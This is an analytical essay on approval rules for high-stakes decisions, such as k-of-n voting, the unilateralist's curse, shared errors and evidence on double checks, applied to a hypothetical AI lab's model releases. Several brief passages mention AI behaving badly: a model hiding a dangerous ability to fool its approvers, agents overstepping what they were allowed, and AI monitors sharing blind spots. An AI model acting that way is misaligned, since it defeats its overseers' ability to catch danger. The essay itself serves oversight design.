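If five people each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

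If all n people must agree, the action goes ahead only when every one of them is wrong:

pⁿ

With five people this is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

Under a k-of-n rule, the action goes ahead if at least k people are wrong. Take a 3-of-5 rule. The chance that three particular people are wrong and the other two are right is 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.00081. There are ten ways to choose the three, which gives 0.0081. Adding the chance that exactly four are wrong (0.00045) and the chance that all five are (0.00001) gives 0.00856, or about 0.86%. The general formula is

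Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n.

The same formula gives the chance that a safe action goes ahead, if p is instead the chance that an approver accepts a safe action. Suppose p is 90%.

| Rule | Chance that a dangerous action goes ahead | Chance that a safe action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 90% |
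| Any 1 of 5 | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 92% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring unanimity is very safe but blocks two in every five safe actions. The 3-of-5 and 4-of-5 rules both stop more dangerous actions than a single approver would, and block fewer safe ones. The 2-of-5 rule, which has the same form as the voting rule for American missile crews, stops only slightly more dangerous actions than a single approver would.

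Northmere's amended rule requires approval from the chief executive and at least four of the six members of the safety group. With the same inputs, a dangerous release would get through 0.013% of the time and a safe one 89% of the time, compared with 10% and 90% under the original rule, when the chief executive decided alone. If the seven people were independent, the new rule would greatly reduce the risk of a dangerous release while blocking few additional safe ones.

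### Choosing between two kinds of mistake

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Sah and Stiglitz studied how an organization's structure combines the errors of people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. They compared a "hierarchy", where every level must approve a project, with a "polyarchy", where any one unit can accept it. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), they added committees in which at least k of n members must approve, and worked out when a stricter rule is worth having.

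The best number of approvers depends on how many proposals are dangerous and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose Northmere considers 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are dangerous. Refusing a safe proposal does the world 1 unit of harm, and approving a dangerous one does 1,000.

| Rule | Dangerous proposals approved, on average | Safe proposals refused, on average | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
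| One approver | 5 | 95 | 5,095 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.43 | 8 | 436 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.023 | 77 | 100 |
| All 5 | 0.0005 | 389 | 390 |

The best of these rules is 4-of-5. Unanimity leads to almost four times the total loss, nearly all of it from good proposals that Northmere rejects. But if approving a dangerous proposal causes a loss of 100,000 units, unanimity becomes the best rule, with a total loss of 439 units compared with 2,377 for 4-of-5. Two people can therefore agree about how reliable the approvers are and still want different rules because they disagree about how much harm a dangerous proposal would do.

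Sah and Stiglitz show that a committee should require more approvals when the proposals it sees are worse. They also show that if approvers are as likely to approve a bad proposal as to reject a good one, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as they become more accurate. If Northmere's approvers were wrong 1% of the time instead of 10%, and a dangerous approval still counted as a loss of 1,000 units, the best rule would be 3-of-5, a simple majority. That rule would let through so few dangerous proposals that requiring a fourth signature would mostly block good ones.

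Reviewing proposals also takes up approvers' time. If five approvers review a proposal one after another and stop at the first refusal, a dangerous proposal takes an average of 1.1 reviews and a safe one about 4.1. A committee whose members all review every proposal does five reviews each time. But reviewing in sequence takes longer when approvers keep saying yes, and Sah and Stiglitz point out that a project can lose value if a competitor acts during the delay.

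The best-known mathematical argument for trusting a group is Condorcet's jury theorem, which the French mathematician published in 1785. It assumes that voters judge independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. The chance that the majority is right then rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each voter is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time in a group of three, 0.86% in a group of five and 0.27% in a group of seven.

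The theorem also implies that if each approver is more likely to be wrong than right, adding approvers makes a wrong decision more likely. Suppose a model hides a dangerous ability so well that it fools each approver 60% of the time. A majority of five would then be wrong 68% of the time. Northmere would do better with one approver, but improving its tests would help more.

### The unilateralist's curse

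Condorcet's theorem applies when a group follows its majority. If any member can act alone, the most optimistic member decides, and a larger group will usually contain somebody more optimistic. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even if everyone is unbiased and cares only about the common good, because honest estimates of an action's value vary and the highest one determines whether anyone acts.

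In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one decides that the benefits exceed the costs, and the planet cools. A real example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly said that "a few rabbits could do little harm", but the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

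In the mathematical version, an action has a true value, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each person estimates that value with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person acts wrongly about 16% of the time. The formula for "any one of n" then gives a chance of about 50% that at least one of four people acts wrongly, and 97% for twenty people.

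Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy.

1. People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may resolve the disagreement, but people often still disagree after a full discussion, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous action.
2. Each person can allow for the possibility of being the most optimistic of the group, and act only if the estimate clears a higher bar. In one version of the model, the best bar is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four.
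3. People can keep their own opinions but let a group procedure decide, such as an existing law or a majority vote. Their slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought".

If four people can each act alone, and each requires an estimated value above 1 instead of above 0, the chance that at least one of them takes a harmful action with a value of -1 falls from about 50% to 9%. An action with a value of +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time. In a five-person simulation, a majority vote did nearly as well as someone who knew the true value. Even letting the tallest person decide worked much better than letting everyone act alone.

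The curse also applies when any member can block an action. The most pessimistic member then decides, and too few good actions go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues' example is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Northmere would have the same problem under its unanimity rule, which lets through only 59% of safe actions.

### Have people who acted alone done more good than harm?

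The main objection to the principle of conformity is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought this was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the world might not be better off if people had always followed their principle. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects more strongly, citing people such as Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who tried to get doctors to wash their hands. It argues that laws, loyalty and fear of punishment already discourage people from acting alone, so another general rule against doing so would mostly slow progress.

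Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority, but that would not make it harmless where people now defer less. Neither side has a count of the cases, so individual examples of success or failure cannot settle the matter.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, more usefully divides the cases by whether later checks can catch a mistake. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, even if other researchers would not, because many later stages of testing exist to catch a bad drug. The curse matters most where society lacks such checks, as with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies. Armstrong thought future AI would combine all three.

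Regulation has grown since 2016, but the distinction between reversible and irreversible actions still helps with AI. There is a good case for letting an engineer run a small experiment on an isolated computer without anyone else's agreement, because colleagues can catch a mistake later. The case for letting anyone publish a model's weights alone is weak, because publication is irreversible.

### Mistakes that approvers share

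The calculations so far depend heavily on independence. Suppose instead that a share b of each approver's mistakes has a common cause. With probability bp, the common cause misleads everyone. Apart from that, each person makes separate mistakes with probability (1 − b)p. The chance that all n people wrongly approve is then about

bp + ((1 − b)p)ⁿ

With b = 0.3 and p = 0.1, bp is 3%. It does not depend on n, so the risk cannot fall below 3% however many people sign.

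| People who must all approve | Risk if mistakes are independent | Risk if 30% of mistakes have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.03% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.00% |

A second approver is still well worth having, because it cuts the risk by about two-thirds. A third lowers it by less than half a percentage point, and a fourth and fifth lower it by almost nothing. With five approvers, the calculation that assumes independence understates the risk by a factor of about 3,000.

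Shared mistakes also weaken the case for unanimity. With the same inputs, requiring all five of Northmere's approvers to agree, instead of three, would reduce the risk from about 3.3% to 3.0%. If their mistakes about safe actions were still independent, the stricter rule would also increase the share of safe actions refused from about 1% to 41%.

Engineers use the same idea, which they call the beta factor, to calculate how often backup equipment fails. *Common Cause Failures*, a set of university lecture slides by Rausand, describes two pressure sensors that share one connection to a pipe. If solids block the connection, both sensors miss a dangerous rise in pressure. Both may also fail because somebody miscalibrated them in the same way. To find such weaknesses, engineers look for features the equipment shares, such as design, software, staff, procedures and location.

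One industrial safety standard estimates b with a checklist of about 40 questions, which gives values between 0.5% and 10% depending on the type of equipment. The 30% assumed for people is therefore high by engineering standards, but it could easily be too low for Northmere, whose approvers read the same report and work for the same chief executive. In the Bybit attack, where all the signers relied on the same compromised website, b was closer to 100%.

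A vote can hide this kind of dependence. One reader of *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* imagined a population in which 90% of people get their opinion on a topic from the same guru. A vote would show overwhelming agreement with the guru, but nearly all of those votes would add no new evidence.

Reducing b, the shared part, can lower the risk more than adding approvers. If Northmere cut b from 30% to 15%, two approvers would have a combined risk of about 2.2%, which is lower than a hundred approvers could achieve at 30%. Northmere might do this by having one approver rely on tests from an outside group that used different methods.

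The formula simplifies reality in two ways. It assumes that a common cause misleads either everybody or nobody, whereas a misleading chart might fool three approvers out of five. It also keeps p fixed, so a lower b means more separate mistakes. Rausand calls this strange, since removing a cause of failure should reduce the total. If Northmere replaced a faulty test with a good one, p would presumably fall too, and the benefit would be larger than the formula implies.

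### When a second approver makes people less careful

People may check a decision less carefully when they know a colleague will also check it. Suppose a single approver at Northmere would wrongly accept 10% of dangerous actions. Northmere adds a second approver, both check less carefully, and each now wrongly accepts a dangerous action with a higher probability, q. If their mistakes are independent, both approve a dangerous action with probability q², which is worse than the original 10% once q exceeds the square root of 0.1, or about 0.32.

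So two approvals would be worse than one only if each person became more than three times as careless, which is possible when people have many requests to get through. Two programmers who each approved 93% of an AI agent's requests without reading them would together let through 86% of the dangerous ones, compared with 10% for a single colleague who read every request but still missed one dangerous request in ten.

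If the approvers share 30% of their mistakes, the break-even error rate for two approvers falls from 0.32 to about 0.24, so they can relax much less before the second approval does harm. Adding more approvers raises the break-even rate again, but never above one-third, because beyond that the shared mistakes alone exceed 10%.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan (2004) asked a similar question about guards at nuclear facilities and argued that more guards could produce less security. Besides common-cause errors, he described shirking, where people leave the work to others, and overcompensation, where they take more risks because they feel protected. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tested all three ideas in a computer simulation and found support for two, including common-cause errors. A simulation can show that an effect is possible, but not how large it is among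 real guards.

Overcompensation is easy to overlook because it does not change p. Two careful, independent approvers would let through 1% of dangerous proposals, compared with 10% for one. But staff might submit riskier proposals because they expect the approvers to catch anything serious. If they submitted ten times as many dangerous proposals, as many would get through as with one approver.

### Voting as if only your vote matters

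Requiring unanimity can also lead to mistakes even when every approver is diligent. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models juries whose members must all agree before they convict. In the model, this rule can lead to many convictions of innocent people as well as many acquittals of guilty ones. The chance of convicting an innocent defendant may rise as the jury gets larger.

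We can apply their reasoning to Northmere, where an approval corresponds to a vote to convict. Suppose five people must all approve a release, half the models they see are dangerous, and each person's private reading of the evidence is right 90% of the time. They consider a wrong approval and a wrong refusal equally bad, and they vote without conferring.

Amira's reading suggests that the model is dangerous, but she should still approve the release if the other four approvers are voting honestly. A single refusal blocks the release, so her vote matters only if the other four approve. In that case, four people have seen signs of safety and only she has seen a sign of danger. That combination is 729 times as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one.

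But the other four can reason in the same way. If everyone ignored their own reading, their approvals would contain no information, and Amira would no longer have a reason to trust them. In the stable result, an approver who sees signs of danger approves anyway about half the time.

| Rule and behaviour | Dangerous model released | Safe model released |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 must approve, honest votes | 0.001% | 59% |
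| All 5 must approve, strategic votes | 5.0% | 77% |
| 3 of 5 must approve | 0.86% | 99% |

Strategic voting makes unanimity worse than a simple majority on both counts. Under the 3-of-5 rule, Amira's vote matters only when the other four are split two against two. Their votes then cancel out, so she has no reason to go against her own reading. If approvers vote strategically under unanimity, the chance of releasing a dangerous model also grows with the number of approvers, from 1% with two to 2.9% with three and 7.0% with twelve.

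The effect is much smaller when people think a wrong release is far worse than a wrong refusal. If it is 1,000 times worse, as assumed earlier, and only 5% of models are dangerous, five strategic approvers would release a dangerous model about 0.03% of the time. If a wrong release were bad enough, nobody would vote against their own reading. The theory is therefore more worrying for decisions with moderate stakes than for ones that everyone regards as potentially catastrophic.

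Approvers can also talk to each other before they vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* extends this kind of model to include communication and mistrials, and defends the unanimity rule. If Northmere's approvers share the same aims and compare notes first, the others can tell Amira what they saw, so she doesn't have to guess, and she can tell them what worried her. An approver whose bonus depends on the launch may have less reason to be candid.

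Few executives will calculate the odds of casting the deciding vote, but a simpler version of Amira's reasoning is common in offices: the other four are sensible people and they have all signed, so it is probably fine. Northmere could reduce this temptation by having approvers write down their own assessments before they learn how anyone else voted.

### Five companies

The public faces the combined risk from all the companies that build frontier models. Suppose five companies have each developed a dangerous model, and each requires two independent approvers who are wrong 10% of the time. Each company then has a 1% chance of a wrong release. The chance that at least one of them makes that mistake is

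1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

If one company adopted rules so strict that it never made the mistake, the chance of at least one wrong release would fall only to 3.9%, and the public would still face about four-fifths of the original risk. If all five companies reduced their chance of error to 0.1%, that chance would fall to about 0.5%. If each company made ten such decisions at the original error rate, the chance of at least one wrong release would be about 40%.

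Shared mistakes have a different effect between companies than within one. If 30% of each company's errors had a common cause, the chance that at least one of the five companies released a dangerous model would fall from 4.9% to about 3.7%, because the errors would more often happen together. But an error with a common cause would lead all five to release dangerous models at once.

The 1% may also depend on what rivals are doing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence. In its basic version, the size of a possible catastrophe has no effect on a company's choice to lead or follow, because the company would suffer the same harm whoever caused it. In another version, a company believes its own system would be safer than a rival's. The worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the sooner it is willing to go first, even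 if its safety work is inadequate.

In the original unilateralist's curse, honest people make random errors. In this model, the most worried companies may move fastest, and several of them could believe at the same time that they are the safest. The model is simplified, but Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. An approval rule inside such a company will not help much if the approvers all believe that holding back would be more dangerous.

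A check that covers every company can reduce the risk further. Suppose one reviewer could veto any of the five companies' releases and caught 90% of the dangerous models that the companies' own approvers missed. The total risk would fall from 4.9% to about 0.5%, as long as the reviewer's mistakes were independent of the companies'. A government is the obvious candidate, but its veto would apply only within its own country. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, if each country follows only its own law, the same problem arises between countries, and the country with the most favorable view of an action is the most likely to allow it.

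## What studies of second approvals have measured

Nurses at one children's hospital almost always followed the rule that a second nurse must check certain medicines, but the check made no significant difference to the number of errors. In a laboratory bribery game, corrupt deals succeeded more often when two officials had to agree than when one decided alone. Other results are more encouraging, and how much a second approval helps seems to depend mostly on what the second person looks at and what they stand to gain.

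None of these measurements come from AI companies, which do not publish how many releases their approvers refuse or how those compare with the ones they approve. Outsiders therefore can't compare companies' approval rules by their results. They can learn little even from the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee formally requested, because they don't know what would have happened without them. The best data comes from places where people make the same kind of decision thousands of times.

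### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies of this practice and found too little evidence to say that it reduces errors. Only three were of good quality. One found fewer errors with a double check, another found no significant difference, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule.

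In one experiment, researchers gave 43 pairs of nurses a simulated patient and planted two errors. Of the nurses who had to double-check, 33% caught a wrong dose, compared with 9% of those who did not. All of them caught a wrong drug, compared with 54%. Describing these results as "no significant difference" can be misleading, because the differences were large but the experiment was too small to rule out chance. The two groups were also handling different medicines.

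A much larger trial, published in 1992, compared single and double checks of 129,234 doses on three wards of an Australian geriatric unit. The recorded error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, a fall of 29%. If the first nurse made as many mistakes either way, the second missed 71% of them. That is about twice the 35% missed in the previous section's example, where the second approver shared 30% of the first one's mistakes. The 29% is uncertain because errors fell on all three wards during the trial and the count relied partly on voluntary reports.

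Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, looked more closely at what the second nurse does. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital, which required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's records, without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

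| What the nurses did when the rule required a double check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| "Primed" check, in which the first nurse shared information that could influence the second | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

For these doses, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the other 1,577 doses. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416 than for the rest, and the potential harm was smaller too.

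A true reduction of 20% would fit both results, so the data does not quite support the conclusion that voluntary checks work and compulsory ones do not. Nurses who volunteer for an extra check may also be more careful in general. The study included only 36 independent checks, which is far too few to tell whether such checks fail. It does show that a hospital can achieve more than 90% compliance with a two-person rule even though almost none of the checks are independent.

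In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices agreed with Koyama and colleagues that good studies are scarce but defended the judicious use of independent checks. That seems reasonable, because if nearly all the checks researchers observe are primed, the disappointing results are weak evidence about independent checks.

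*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a later review, describes an independent check as one in which the second nurse compares the prepared dose with the doctor's original order before looking at the first nurse's verification. Staff often do much less. In the simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. They checked the dosage most often, but only 48% of them did so. A record that two people had checked the medicine would not have shown how few items they completed.

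AI companies could use the independent procedure for requests to access model weights. When Priya asks to copy Northmere's weights, Tom could open the work order himself and write down which data centre it names before he sees what she has typed. In Westbrook and colleagues' study, a double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Northmere's staff could easily spend that long on each of a few sensitive requests a day, but not on every action by an AI agent.

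A second nurse can check a dose against the doctor's order, but the people who approve a model's release have no document that gives the right answer. They have to judge evidence that may be incomplete, so even an independent second opinion could be less useful than it is on a hospital ward.

### What a stricter rule changes

Sah and Stiglitz's theory predicts that requiring more people to agree will reduce wrong approvals and increase wrong refusals. Csaszar tested this in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (2012) on 609 American mutual funds, which made more than 150,000 decisions to buy shares between late 2004 and early 2007.

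In 233 of the funds, all the managers apparently had to agree on a purchase. In 52, several managers could each buy shares alone, and the other 324 had a single manager. Csaszar counted a purchase as a wrong approval if the share then did worse than the average of those the fund might have bought, and counted passing over a share that did better than average as a wrong refusal. He compared each fund's results with those of 100,000 randomly chosen portfolios of the same size, so that a fund would not look worse simply because it bought more.

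As the theory predicted, funds whose managers could each act alone made more bad purchases and missed fewer good ones than funds that required agreement. They also bought about 30% to 50% more shares. Funds with one manager fell in between but were not clearly different from those that required agreement.

But the rule changed which mistakes the funds made without reducing the total, and none of the three structures did better overall than picking shares at random. Share prices are extremely hard to predict, so a second manager's agreement adds little information. Csaszar still recommends requiring agreement where wrong approvals do more harm than wrong refusals.

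The effect was also small. The funds' structure, size and other measured characteristics together explained less than 3% of the variation in either kind of mistake. Structure had no significant effect on decisions to sell. Fund managers told Csaszar that they thought carefully about purchases but that sales were often semi-automatic, and an approval rule cannot do much when the people it covers are not really making a decision.

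The funds had chosen their own structures, so cautious firms may have preferred to require agreement. Csaszar inferred the structures from published descriptions. When a description named several managers but did not say how they worked, he assumed they decided together. Almost no funds used a rule in between, such as four of six, so the study cannot show whether such rules work as well as the mathematics suggests. Unlike a company that publishes a model's weights, a fund makes many small purchases, can sell a bad one, and learns within months how it did.

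Laboratory evidence is more favorable to unanimity than the theory was. In the previous section's voting model, Amira approves a release despite her own doubts because her vote matters only if everyone else has approved. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested whether people vote this way in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. Groups of three or six people decided, in effect, whether to convict a defendant who might be innocent. Some groups needed a majority to convict and others needed unanimity, and some could discuss the case first.

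Under unanimity, many participants did vote to convict even though their own information suggested innocence. But Guarnaschelli and colleagues report that groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. A model that allows for voting mistakes fits both findings. A single no vote blocks a unanimous conviction, whether the voter had a good reason or made a mistake.

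For Northmere, this suggests that Amira might talk herself into approving a dangerous model, but that all five approvers are less likely to do so than the theory implies. However, the participants had no careers or shares at stake, and each had separate information, unlike approvers who have all read the same report.

Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, found that majority rule with a veto worked better than plain unanimity. With a veto available, a voter with a mild doubt can vote no without stopping the proposal, and use the veto only when the evidence is strong. Northmere could require three of five approvals and also let any approver block a release by stating a serious safety objection in writing. The way the rule was presented in the experiment probably also changed how people voted, so the wording on the approval form would matter.

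### When both approvers gain from saying yes

Governments and anti-corruption groups often recommend the "four-eyes principle", which requires at least two people to conduct a piece of business. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the principle against bribery with 192 participants in Munich and found that two officials were easier to bribe than one.

In each of ten rounds, a participant playing a client could send money to an official, who could reject or keep it. An official who kept it could then do the client a favour. The favour earned the client 16 units and cost the official 4, while other people lost 24. The losses fell on other participants in some sessions and reduced a donation to Doctors Without Borders in others.

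In some versions, two officials had to agree. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and decided again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they didn't reach agreement, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block the corrupt deal.

With one official, 25% of the possible deals succeeded. With two officials, 47% succeeded when each received the full bribe and 42% when they had to split it. If two officials had each independently agreed 25% of the time, only about 6% would have succeeded. Schikora's explanation is that pairs were better at working out how to make money from a long relationship with the client. Arguments about harm to other people tended not to prevail.

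The instructions never mentioned bribery, so some participants may have seen only a game about money. The same people stayed together for all ten rounds, which gave them time to build trust. Nobody in the experiment could report a bribe, whereas a real official might fear that a colleague would.

The result also depends on the set-up. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) tested a rule that two people had to agree before a bribe was paid, rather than before one was accepted. The rule had no effect in a single round, but it reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Unlike Schikora's officials, the two people could not talk to each other.

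Whether a second approval helps may well depend on whether the two approvers talk first. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) had two officials decide on each bribe and let about half of the pairs chat for 30 seconds beforehand. It is a student's seminar paper, and the 177 participants played for snacks, but the pattern is striking.

| What the two officials did | Could not talk | Could talk |
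|---|---|---|
| Both accepted the bribe | 25% | 41% |
| Both rejected it | 25% | 38% |
| They disagreed | 50% | 21% |

Officials accepted bribes about half the time, whether or not they had talked to each other first. Without a conversation, both accepted 25% of the time, the rate expected if they decided independently. After talking, they usually made the same choice, so both accepted more often and both refused more often. The rule required two consents in either case, but the second gave much less protection after the officials had talked. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the same people played several rounds and the statistical test apparently treated every bribe as a separate case.

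The same problem can arise at an AI company without bribes. If all five approvers hold shares that will rise on launch day, they all gain from saying yes, much as Schikora's two officials did, so each has a reason not to use their veto.

These games don't test whether discussion helps by letting people share evidence, because the officials had none to share and already knew who would be hurt. If Northmere's approvers wrote down their assessments before talking, the board could see when, for example, three had doubts before the meeting and nobody did afterwards, and could ask what changed their minds.

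### How much less careful do people become?

The argument that extra guards can make a nuclear site less safe depends on how much people relax when others share the work. In Sagan's example of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and every guard's effectiveness falls by 15 percentage points each time another joins, so six guards are each 0% effective.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows how much the result depends on how the guards' loss of effectiveness is calculated. If each new guard instead cuts the others' current effectiveness by 15%, it never falls to zero. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming they succeed or fail independently.

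| Guards | Each loses 15 percentage points per new guard | Each becomes 15% less effective per new guard | Each becomes 5% less effective per new guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in every column, but the models give completely different results for a sixth guard. Bunn thinks the second or third column is more plausible, because many sites employ large numbers of guards and the people who run those sites evidently do not think the guards are useless. He adds that guards may even work harder in a larger group. Some guards at American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they felt outgunned, and they might stay if they had more colleagues.

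Bunn pointed out that no public data showed how strong any of these effects were. In a later panel discussion, published as CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan called their exchange theoretical and recalled that it had made them both realise how little good empirical work existed on insiders who turn against their employers. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* is therefore a good reason to measure what happens when a company adds approvers, but weak evidence that a second or third approver makes things worse.

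### The objection that stopped halfway up

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Several levels of managers had approved the flight. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, had recommended against launching in such cold weather because they feared the rubber seals in the boosters would not work properly. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F, and the forecast for the morning was close to freezing.

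Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the recommendation in a telephone conference. Thiokol asked for a break, during which four of its senior managers overruled the engineers. A colleague told one of the four, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch.

The Marshall managers did not tell the officials above them about the engineers' objection. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that those officials made the final decision without knowing about it. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

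Formally, every level had to agree, and a refusal at any of them would have stopped the flight. But the upper levels based their approval on what the lower ones had told them, so another manager at the top would have received the same incomplete account and probably signed as well. Like the testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update, the engineers had noticed something important but could not stop the decision.

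Challenger is a single case, studied because it ended in disaster. We can't learn from it how often engineers had objected before flights that went well, so we don't know how many good launches a veto for engineers would have blocked. The case does support a less drastic measure than a veto. If Northmere's testers object to a release, every later approver could receive the objection in the testers' own words, even if their manager disagrees. The manager could still overrule them but could not remove the objection from the file.

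### AI models that make the same mistakes

AI companies increasingly have one model check another's work, and a Claude model has reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its models' risks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues tested whether different models give independent opinions. They studied more than 350 language models, using two public sets of test results and a task in which models screened job applications.

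On one test set, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same basic design tended to share more errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

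Many of the open models in the study were modified versions of a few families, such as Llama and Qwen, so some of the overlap in their mistakes is unsurprising. The models are also much weaker than those of late 2026. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the study gives some reason to worry that different models will share the mistakes that remain.

The value of a second approval depends on how often the second checker is wrong when the first is, for example by missing the same danger. The 60% figure does not measure this. An approver normally answers yes or no, so two checkers that are both wrong always agree.

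If the Anthropic model that missed 17% of the cases in which an agent had overstepped were paired with a second model that also missed 17%, the two together would miss about 3% if their mistakes were independent. They would miss about 10% if the second model missed 60% of the cases that the first had missed. A company can measure this overlap by giving both models the same set of known dangerous actions and counting those that both miss.

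Relying on AI-written evaluations creates a related problem. Giving each of Northmere's five approvers a summary of the test results written by a different model would be better than giving them all the same summary, but perhaps not by much if the models tend to overlook the same things. At least one approver should read a sample of the original test records, as the second nurse should read the original order.

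### What AI companies could measure

A company could run a fair test of its approval rules, but releases alone would not provide enough data. Suppose one approver wrongly accepts 10% of dangerous proposals and two approvers together accept 3.5%, as in the earlier example with shared mistakes. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a study would need about 230 dangerous proposals under each rule. If 5% of proposals are dangerous, it would need roughly 4,700 proposals under each rule, which is more than any company could collect from its model releases.

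Companies make thousands of smaller decisions about access to weights, changes to infrastructure and permissions for agents. They could randomly assign the less sensitive requests to three groups. One group would go to a single approver, another to two people who see each other's answers, and the third to two people who answer separately. Comparing the groups would show whether a second person helps and whether any benefit depends on the two answering separately. The hospital studies could not show this with only 36 independent checks.

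The security team could add harmless imitations of dangerous requests rather than wait for real ones. For example, it might send a request to copy weights to an unapproved server, with the system set to block the copy whatever the approvers decide. American nuclear sites already do something similar with mock attacks, in which both sides carry equipment like laser tag gear. Bunn suggests using these exercises to measure how the number of guards affects their performance. He also wants people independent of the guards to design the exercises, because guards are unlikely to look hard for signs of their own shirking.

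Guards know when a mock attack is happening, so they may be unusually alert. Northmere could mix its imitations in with ordinary requests without announcing them. People would soon learn that any request might be a test, which could make them more careful for as long as the tests continued. That would be good for security, but the results would be a poor guide to a company that runs no tests.

For releases, approvers could practise on evidence files from older models whose problems later became known. Some files could contain a planted flaw, such as a test that never ran properly. Several panels could judge the same file under different rules. The exercise would be artificial and lack the pressure of a launch date, but it would resemble a release decision more closely than a nurse's check or a share purchase does.

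The company would also need to keep better records of its real decisions.

| What to record | What it would help to find out |
|---|---|
| Every proposal, including those that approvers refused or staff withdrew | How many safe proposals the rule blocks |
| Conditions that approvers imposed | Whether approvers make releases safer without refusing them |
| Each approver's first judgement and the evidence behind it | Whether approvers tend to make the same mistakes |
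| Dissent, and who received it | Whether objections reach the final decision-maker |
| Waivers, emergency overrides and other bypasses | How often the rule applies in practice |
| Later incidents, including near misses | How many dangerous proposals got through |

Evidence about refusals is the easiest to lose. Csaszar could study mutual funds only because he could see which shares they had passed over and what happened to the price afterward. Most organizations keep no such record, and a refused AI model has no share price to show whether the refusal was a mistake. A company could still learn something by letting a small group use the refused model under supervision, or by watching what happens when a competitor releases a similar one.

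The company must also look for incidents in the same way under every rule. One hospital trial in Koyama and colleagues' review, covering 5,238 insulin injections, used nurses' anonymous reports to count errors after double checks but medical records to count them after single checks. Nurses report only some of their errors, so double checks could have looked better even if they prevented none.

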